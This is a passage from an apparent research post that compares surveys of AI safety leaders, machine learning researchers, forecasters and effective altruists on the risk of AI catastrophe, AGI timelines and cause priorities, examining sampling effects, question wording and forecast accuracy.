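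- because humanity does too little technical safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%);
- because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. The event respondents were asked about is much broader than extinction. One respondent pointed out that a wonderful future would count if it could have been drastically better.

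In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the survey's claim about too little research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 people who clearly belonged to that group (58%) did so. The field may have changed between the prediction and the survey, but the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed also seem to have overestimated their colleagues' pessimism.

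In another survey of the field in 2021, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, again broadly defined, was 10% and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5%. The safety field's typical long-run estimates have therefore ranged from 10% to 30%, depending on who asked and how, and the Summit's 25% is towards the top of that range.

### The dispute over the Summit's sample

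When the organisers published the results on the EA Forum, one reader objected that the guest list favoured people who shared a set of ideas associated with effective altruism and a few offices where many of its AI researchers work. The reader estimated that these ideas make up perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The reader added that some attendees had read memos by prominent members of the community before filling in the survey, so publishing the answers as the view of the field's "leaders and key thinkers" mostly gave more attention to people who already had a lot of it.

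The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who share certain views, but thought the memos influenced answers less than the reader feared. Many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading them, and after the organisers made an early selection, attendees' votes decided which memos were prominent. The organiser also said the survey showed a wide range of opinion.

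The argument about memos matters mainly for the Summit's questions on priorities, since the memos argued for more work on people using AI to seize power. The guest list matters more for the probability of catastrophe, but it is unclear which way it distorts the result. Another commenter named several schools of thought that differ from the one in question, including MIRI, the campaign to pause AI, and academic machine learning. An attendee guessed that about half of these schools were decently represented. People from MIRI or the pause campaign would probably have raised the median, while academics might have lowered it.

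### Comparing the two groups

The closest match to the Summit's question is the ESPAI question with a hundred-year limit. The medians are 25% and 5%, so the typical Summit attendee gives a probability five times as high. Another way to compare them is by odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Odds are useful here because a ratio of probabilities has a ceiling. Nobody can give five times 25%. The ratio of the odds is

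(0.25 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 19/3 ≈ 6.3

The means are much closer together, at 34.1% and 14.4%, a ratio of about 2.4, because a worried minority pulls up the average among ML researchers. The typical member of each group thinks catastrophe is less likely than not.

The distributions overlap a good deal:

| | Summit, 2026 | ESPAI, hundred-year question, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 5% |
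| Mean | 34.1% | 14.4% |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% | Near 0% to about 20% |
| Standard deviation | 24.2 points | 22.2 points |

Roughly a quarter of the ML researchers gave 20% or more, a higher figure than at least a quarter of the Summit's attendees gave. The attendees' mean was about 0.88 standard deviations higher than the ML researchers'. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen attendee would give a higher figure than a randomly chosen ML researcher about 73% of the time. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the real answers bunch near zero and have a long tail. Still, the difference between the means is much bigger than any AE Studio found between the personalities of alignment researchers and effective altruists.

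If ESPAI's respondents were typical of the roughly 18,500 authors it reached, more than 4,000 of those authors would put the risk at 20% or higher, many times the number of people at the Summit. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, the number would be well over 1,000.

The surveys differ in ways that affect the ratio of five. The Summit's question covered every cause of catastrophe, which raises its figure by comparison. If attendees attributed two thirds of the risk to AI, the 25% would fall to about 17% and the ratio to a little over three, though people who work on AI safety may well attribute nearly all of it to AI. The Summit's question also had an earlier deadline, 2100 rather than ESPAI's 2123, which lowers its figure by comparison. The surveys were more than two years apart, and nobody knows how ML researchers would answer now.

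### Could the samples alone create the gap?

People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of AI safety, so AI safety researchers would be more worried than ML researchers even without any special knowledge. We can use the ESPAI figures to estimate how strong this effect could be.

If every ML researcher who put the hundred-year risk at 10% or more moved into safety, and no one else did, about 41% of the sample would move. Their median estimate would be 20% or slightly higher. That median falls at the 79.5th percentile of all respondents (the 59% who gave less than 10%, plus half of the remaining 41%), and about three quarters of all respondents gave 20% or less. Their mean would be around 30%, because the other 59% all gave less than 10% and so contributed little to the overall average.

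Those figures are close to the Summit's median of 25% and mean of 34%. Selection alone could therefore produce nearly the whole gap, even if studying the subject changed nobody's estimate. But safety researchers may also have raised their estimates because of what they learned, and ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject did give somewhat higher figures than the rest. The gap by itself is not evidence that specialists know something other researchers have missed, or that they are wrong.

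A survey at Harvard shows that a more strongly self-selected group can give higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used an adapted version of the ESPAI question to survey people who came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only 10 of the 89 people who completed both surveys called themselves experts. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about twice the figure for the Summit, whose attendees work on these risks for a living.

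The question differed slightly from ESPAI's. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and gave them ranges to choose from. That may have raised the answers, but most of the difference from ESPAI surely comes from who chooses to attend such a talk. After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

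Kauk put the original ESPAI question to 241 language models, which have no career or social circle to protect. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a range about a sixth as wide as the one among researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating a blend of published opinion. Anyone who asks a chatbot what experts believe about this risk is likely to wrongly conclude that they agree.

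### What about effective altruists?

The EA surveys described so far asked how promising or important work on AI risk is, not how likely a catastrophe is. Someone may put the risk at 2% and still think it the world's most important problem because so much is at stake. Others may think that nothing useful can be done, even if they put the risk at 30%.

An informal poll on the EA Forum asked for the probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life. The median answer was 15%, but only 12 people responded, which is far too few to draw conclusions about the community. A few of them had probably come from LessWrong, where the author had also advertised the poll. Any claim that effective altruists put the risk at a particular percentage is therefore likely to rest on the views of safety researchers or of a few well-known members.

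Some indirect evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 80 experts, of whom about 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters who took part. Participants estimated the risk of human extinction from various causes, debated for months and earned rewards for persuading each other. Grace and colleagues give the median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

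| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The existential risk experts' estimate of 4.75% was more than twelve times the superforecasters', and months of debate did not bring the two groups to agreement. Yet the experts' figure was far below the 20% to 30% that Bensinger had found the year before, and almost the same as the ESPAI median. There were only 15 of these experts, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap with Bensinger's result. The tournament asked only about extinction, while the other surveys also counted permanent loss of control or of most of the future's value. Outcomes in which people survive may therefore account for much of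 the safety field's high estimates.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. If faster progress means more risk, this is slight evidence against the superforecasters' very low estimate. But accuracy over three years is weak evidence of how well either group can forecast events in 2100.

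### The definition of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its more recent LEAP panel about mass death, so the results can't be compared directly with those from ESPAI or the Summit. In the ninth wave, the institute defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the world's population (over 800 million people today) dies within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one directly. The definition covers such an event even if humanity later recovers, but it doesn't cover a peaceful, permanent loss of human control.

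The experts gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their median estimates were:

| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, from any cause, at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

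Most of these experts are not computer scientists. LEAP's earlier *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 respondents, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives one median for all the experts, which could hide large differences between computer scientists and policy researchers.

The usual order of the groups changes when the threshold for harm is lower. The institute also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters therefore do not dismiss AI risk in general. In the 2022 tournament, they doubted that serious harm would lead to the end of humanity.

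The threshold for catastrophe also explains some alarming headlines. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in several rounds. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports. LEAP's experts gave at most 1% for the same year. But Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, so an expert could easily give both answers without contradiction.

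The gap between safety leaders and ML researchers may have more to do with how fast they expect AI to progress than with their job titles. In LEAP's two scenarios, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and the Summit's median was also five times ESPAI's. In principle, the two groups could agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be and disagree only about how soon it will arrive. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner did tend to see more risk, but the link was weak. The correlation between their AGI dates and their risk estimates was only −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in the estimates.

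## When does each group expect human-level AI?

Leading figures in the safety field typically see a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The best-known date for mainstream ML researchers is 2047, from a 2023 survey. In spring 2026, a panel of experts from several fields gave 2050. There seems to be no comparable date for effective altruists as a whole. Safety researchers probably expect powerful AI sooner than the others, but rewording a question has shifted the answers by more than the gap between these dates.

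### Two dates from the same survey

In ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning machines that can do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

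Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet the forecast for it is 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the gap did not arise because more optimistic people got the HLMI question.

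Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And people who got the FAOL question had just estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. These earlier questions seem the likelier explanation. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably answer with that job in mind, while "every task" is too abstract to suggest a particular example. The missing instruction could explain the 69-year gap only if respondents expected serious disruption to science for decades.

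The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods. The first group's forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The 2047 forecast combines the two.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers before any processing:

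| What respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year typically gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked for the probability that it would arrive within 20 years typically said 30%.

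To combine these answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast for n people is

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and 2047 is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would have been hopeless. Some people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years, and about three such answers are enough to explain why the mean wait for an even chance of FAOL comes out at 784,000 years.

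Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. He also uses the median curve instead of the average one, though he has little confidence that this is an improvement. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The common statement that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 therefore leaves out the much later FAOL answers. This is a good reason not to quote 2047 alone, though 2073 is not necessarily a better figure, since a date between two incompatible answers may be one that hardly anyone believes.

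Researchers also disagreed widely. In Adamczewski's combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, although some of that spread comes from differences in question wording. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Neither citations nor time in the field made a significant difference.

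Most respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* didn't expect human-level AI to become far more capable right away. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### What the safety field expects

In February 2024, AE Studio asked alignment researchers whether they expected AGI within five years. Most did not, although they thought their colleagues did. They answered similarly when asked about superintelligent AI. AE Studio did not report a definition of AGI, so respondents may have had different definitions in mind.

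The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security defined AGI more specifically, as one or more AI systems that could fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They asked attendees to name the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The median of the 59 published answers from February 2026 was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight people also gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030.

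The two surveys' answers are compatible, and they do not show that the field came to expect AGI sooner in the time between them. Only 22% of the Summit's respondents saw an even chance of AGI by 2030, nearly two years after AE Studio's deadline, so most of them would also have rejected AE Studio's statement. Someone who expected AGI in 2033 all along could have given both answers.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

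LEAP provides the most recent dates from outside the safety field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to do two things:

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
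- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which makes them look earlier than an ordinary forecast. For an overall chance of 50%, the chance within the 80% of futures that contain AGI has to reach

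0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%

That is halfway between the 50% that experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. The panel might also take some time to agree that AGI had arrived, which would make the dates later than those for the technology itself.

The institute had no earlier AGI dates for comparison, but it repeated a question from mid-2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 a technology of the century (electricity) and level 9 a technology of the millennium (agriculture). Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.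 The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Expert opinion shifted only a little over nine months of rapid progress, while the gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved.

### How much of the gap is due to the groups?

A 2025 survey by the website AI Digest used ESPAI's definition of HLMI with a group that resembles the safety field. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasts of 421 respondents. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. AI Digest had recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and many had worked in AI for only a few years. About three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least 10%.

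| Group | When asked | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | HLMI: machines better at every task | 2047 |
| ML researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | FAOL: machines better at every occupation | 2116 |
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | February 2024 | AGI, no definition reported | Most did not expect it by early 2029 |
| Safety-leaning forecasters (Epoch AI) | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
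| Safety leaders (Summit) | February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| Experts (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | AI better at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | AI better at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |

Part of the 14-year gap between the Summit's 2033 and ESPAI's 2047 comes from differences in survey method. The Summit's organisers asked people to name a year and reported the median. ESPAI respondents who named a year gave a median of 20 years, or 2043, so a fairer comparison leaves a gap of ten years.

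The surveys were also more than two years apart. ESPAI's HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. If ML researchers had shortened their forecasts by the same eight years, their median would now be about 2035 and the gap would have almost disappeared. The missing ESPAI 2024 results could help show whether they did.

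Differences in definition are harder to adjust for. HLMI covers every task, whereas the Summit's definition of AGI can leave nearly a tenth of roles to humans, so the Summit's date should be earlier. But the Summit's question was about jobs, and its explanation of when a job counts as automatable closely follows ESPAI's FAOL question. Comparing the Summit's 2033 with ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI therefore uses the less similar of ESPAI's two questions. The FAOL date is 2116, which is 83 years after the Summit's. The last tenth of occupations must account for some of that gap, but no survey shows how much.

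The other two surveys in the table suggest that a real difference remains. AI Digest's respondents, surveyed about a year after ESPAI's, used the HLMI definition and gave a date 13 years earlier than ESPAI's 2043. ML researchers' views could have shifted that much in a year, as they had the year before, but LEAP's experts still gave 2050 when surveyed within three months of the Summit. LEAP's definition also leaves out physical work, which should have made the date earlier. One Summit attendee said their own estimate would be one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. However, LEAP's definition is stricter in requiring success in every non-physical occupation, and many of its experts are not ML researchers. Even so, these comparisons make it hard to attribute the whole difference to wording and timing. A difference of about a decade is a reasonable guess.

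Some of that ten-year difference surely reflects who joins the safety field, since people who think AGI is a century away have less reason to spend their careers preparing for it. Many people in the mainstream sample also have short timelines. Among ESPAI respondents who named a year for HLMI, about 15% gave it an even chance of arriving by 2030, three years before the Summit's median date.

### Will current methods be enough?

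Researchers can also disagree about the route to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific association, surveyed its community for a report that a panel of senior researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

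Respondents could skip topics, and only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of those who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475. The figure also doesn't show when respondents expect AGI, because a researcher who thinks AGI needs one more big idea may expect somebody to have it next year. Field put a similar statement about existing methods to both safety researchers and other AI researchers.

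About 62% of the AAAI respondents thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. The AAAI panel was itself keen on these techniques and called for better communication of their successes.

AI improved quickly in 2025. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year, according to Epoch AI. This doesn't settle whether the 76% were right, because a high benchmark score is not AGI and it is unclear how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach".

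### How accurate have the forecasts been?

None of the forecast dates for human-level AI has been tested yet, and they are harder to check than narrower predictions. For example, if HLMI has not arrived by 2028, that would be consistent with both ESPAI's forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 and a forecast of 1%.

ESPAI 2023 included 39 such tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories could, if it chose to, achieve it in less than a year. The combined forecast gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included installing the wiring in a house, writing a paper good enough for a leading ML conference, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem "without more input from humans". The survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million reward for each. The 50% date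 for solving such a problem was later than 2047, the 50% date for HLMI.

That date doesn't fit the HLMI forecast. If machines have an even chance of being better than humans at every task by 2047, they must have at least an even chance of doing this one by then. Respondents again seem to have given an earlier date for "every task" than for a specific, difficult one.

Respondents may have been particularly cautious about predicting the automation of work like their own. The occupations they named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics. They also expected AI researchers to be fully automated later than surgeons.

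A fair test would score all 39 tasks, since any group looks bad if judged only by its worst forecast. One assessment found that by early 2022, AI had progressed faster than ESPAI's 2016 respondents expected in text generation and coding, but more slowly in game playing and robotics. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, forecast dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both. ML researchers have therefore not been too cautious about everything, and fast progress in coding is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to wire a house.

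LEAP's experts also underestimated progress in coding. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. But a reader pointed out that the score meant five correct answers out of 15. The four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the jump was smaller than it looked. In earlier work, the institute had found that both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three widely used benchmarks.

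Something similar happened during the eighth wave, when the panel forecast the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success. METR, the organisation that tracks this, defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Eighteen days later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. On this question superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, with the median superforecaster predicting eight hours by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

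The AI Digest forecasters did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared their median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when they predicted | Median prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (ML research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
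| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some people made their predictions after OpenAI had announced a stronger model, which raised the top scores to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-Bench. This made forecasting easier, but the forecasts were still impressive. Of the five benchmarks, only SWE-Bench had a lower score than predicted.

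They were less successful with events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. On whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, the median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. A standard measure of error for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared distance from the outcome, where 0 is perfect:

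(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The results don't show skill, but three questions are far too few to show a lack of it.

This does not show that safety-leaning forecasters understand AI better than ML researchers do, because the two groups were not asked the same questions. AI Digest's respondents could see recent scores and were predicting one year ahead, while ESPAI's were predicting decades ahead. LEAP's coding forecast is more comparable, but it concerned a different benchmark and a five-year horizon.

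Epoch AI also compared AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those with short timelines predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, and the slight edge for those with longer timelines could easily be chance. Someone can correctly predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think benchmarks leave out much of what real jobs require. Whether the Summit's 2033 or LEAP's 2050 is closer to the truth depends largely on how much benchmarks leave out, which better benchmark forecasts won't settle.

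## Do effective altruists rank AI risk as highly as the safety field does?

Effective altruists probably rank AI risk lower than safety researchers do, although it depends on which effective altruists answer. In the largest recent survey of the community, AI risk tied with global health for first place. In AE Studio's smaller survey, it ranked below global health, animal welfare and the study of which causes do the most good. Even highly engaged effective altruists would spend most of the movement's resources on causes other than AI risk. No survey seems to have asked safety researchers to rank AI risk against malaria or factory farming, but their choice of career suggests they give it high priority.

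### How AE Studio ranked the causes

AE Studio asked effective altruists to rate how promising they found each cause on a list, from −2 to +2, and ranked the causes by total points. The causes with the highest totals were global health and development, farmed and wild animal welfare, and a category that combined effective giving with research on which causes to prioritise.

AI risk and other existential risks did less well but were still fairly popular. They averaged 3.84 out of 5, which is 0.84 on the points scale. At that average, 250 people would give a cause 210 points out of a possible 500. Most respondents saw AI risk as somewhat promising.

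Totals, like averages, can hide divided opinion. This way of counting also favours causes that few people dislike, and respondents could praise every cause on the list without having to choose between them.

### AI risk in the EA Survey

Respondents to the EA Survey rate how much priority each cause should get, on a five-step scale from no resources to "the top priority". In 2024, the average ratings for AI risk and global health were both just below "near-top priority".

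| Cause | Near-top or top priority | Top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | About 70% | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | About 70% | 30% |
| Biosecurity | 62% | 15% |
| Animal welfare | About 55% | 21% |
| Mental health | 19% | 5% |

Global health had a clear lead over AI risk in 2015, when the survey first asked about causes. According to Ballan, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey began to include them. Jamie E and Moss reported in *EA Survey* (2024) that AI risk had nearly caught up by late 2022. They compared each person's ratings of AI risk and global poverty, counting a tie as half, and AI risk came out ahead about half the time.

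Some of the rise may come from changes in who answers. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. If the people who dropped out cared less about AI, the average would rise even if nobody changed their mind. Many effective altruists do change their minds, though. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of respondents had switched their main cause since joining, and 54% of those (about 23% of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks.

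There seems to be no newer ranking. Ballan's 2026 summary uses results from the 2024 round, and a reader asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

### Are the most engaged members keener on AI?

A reader of AE Studio's results was "pretty sure" that support for AI safety is higher among the people most involved in effective altruism, partly because the cause offers so many jobs. AE Studio tested this by comparing newer and older members. It found no significant difference in how promising the two groups considered AI risk, regardless of where it drew the line between them.

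This is weak evidence against the reader's claim. About 65% of the sample had been involved for at least two years, so a comparison at that point sets roughly 162 people against 88. To be statistically significant, the difference between their averages would have to be at least

1.96 × √(1/162 + 1/88) ≈ 0.26

standard deviations, so the test could easily miss a small difference. More importantly, years in the movement are a poor measure of involvement. Someone may have given money every December for ten years and done nothing else, while a newcomer may already work full-time at an EA organisation. AE Studio acknowledged this but had no better measure.

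The EA Survey asks people how engaged they are, and highly engaged respondents are more likely to favor longtermist causes, such as AI risk and biosecurity. In 2022, 47% of them gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% only to "neartermist" ones, such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, 26% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 31% only to neartermist ones. Ballan calls engagement by far the strongest predictor of people's priorities in the 2024 data.

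That year's respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%. These surveys can't show why the two groups differ. Members may come to care more about AI as they become more involved, or people who worry about AI may be more likely to stay because they find more to do in the movement.

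The EA Survey probably overstates the community's focus on AI, because highly engaged members favor longtermist causes more and are more likely to fill in a survey about their movement. The averages imply that about 57% of the 2024 respondents were highly engaged. If the true share in the community were only a quarter, the average for longtermist causes would fall from 35% to 32%, and the average for near-term human causes would rise from 37% to about 42%, widening the gap from 2 points to about 10.

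### Why the rankings differ

The two surveys disagree partly because of their wording. Someone might believe that AI deserves a large share of the movement's money because so much is at stake, but find the work only somewhat promising, and less obviously so than malaria bed nets, because nobody knows how to solve the problem.

A smaller survey of about 600 effective altruists, run just before AE Studio's, gives a useful comparison. Jamie E and Moss report how respondents would divide the movement's resources:

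| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

When people had to make trade-offs, global health ranked above AI, as it did in AE Studio's ranking. The two kinds of animal welfare together got 23.8%, about the same as AI. But AI and other existential risks together got 39.2%, far more than global health. So whether effective altruists put AI first depends partly on whether a survey counts AI risk separately or together with other existential risks.

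AE Studio's sample also seems to have included an unusually large number of animal advocates. Of the 164 people who chose a charity to receive AE Studio's donation, 81 (49%) chose one that helps animals, 56 (34%) chose global health or poverty, and 22 (13%) chose the Long Term Future Fund or a biosecurity programme. The other five chose an organisation that helps people start charities. These choices are an imperfect guide to people's priorities, since some may think $40 does more for a small animal charity than for AI research.

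Still, 31 people, or 19%, chose Wild Animal Initiative, which studies how to improve the lives of wild animals. In the survey of 600 people, Jamie E and Moss estimate that only 2–3% would give wild animal welfare their largest share of resources. At that rate, about three to five people in a group of 164 would do so. Perhaps somebody shared AE Studio's form among wild animal researchers.

The form was also meant for people who don't do technical alignment work. This must have lowered the rating for AI risk, but probably not by much. Suppose alignment researchers make up 10% of the community and would all have answered "very promising". Including them would raise the average from 3.84 to

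0.9 × 3.84 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 3.96

This could change AI's position in a close ranking, but it still leaves the average at about "somewhat promising".

About two thirds of AE Studio's respondents spent more than five hours a week on a cause, which suggests a committed group. Given the engagement pattern in the EA Survey, such a group would be likely to favour AI, but it didn't. This is another sign that its members worked on an unusual mix of causes. The EA Survey is therefore the better guide to how the community rates AI, particularly against animal welfare. AE Studio's finding that global health ranks above AI is more believable, since the survey of 600 found the same order.

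### Do effective altruists accept longtermism?

About a quarter of AE Studio's respondents agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. Longtermism looked more popular in the 2022 EA Survey, where 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

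These results are compatible because the EA Survey asked about an ethical principle, while AE Studio asked about the direction of a shared movement. Someone who cares most about the distant future might still want the movement to work on malaria, either in case they are wrong or because it attracts people who would never join for AI. Answers to the EA Survey clustered into two groups, one for longtermism and one against it. When AE Studio asked whether the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been good, the answers formed an almost perfect bell curve.

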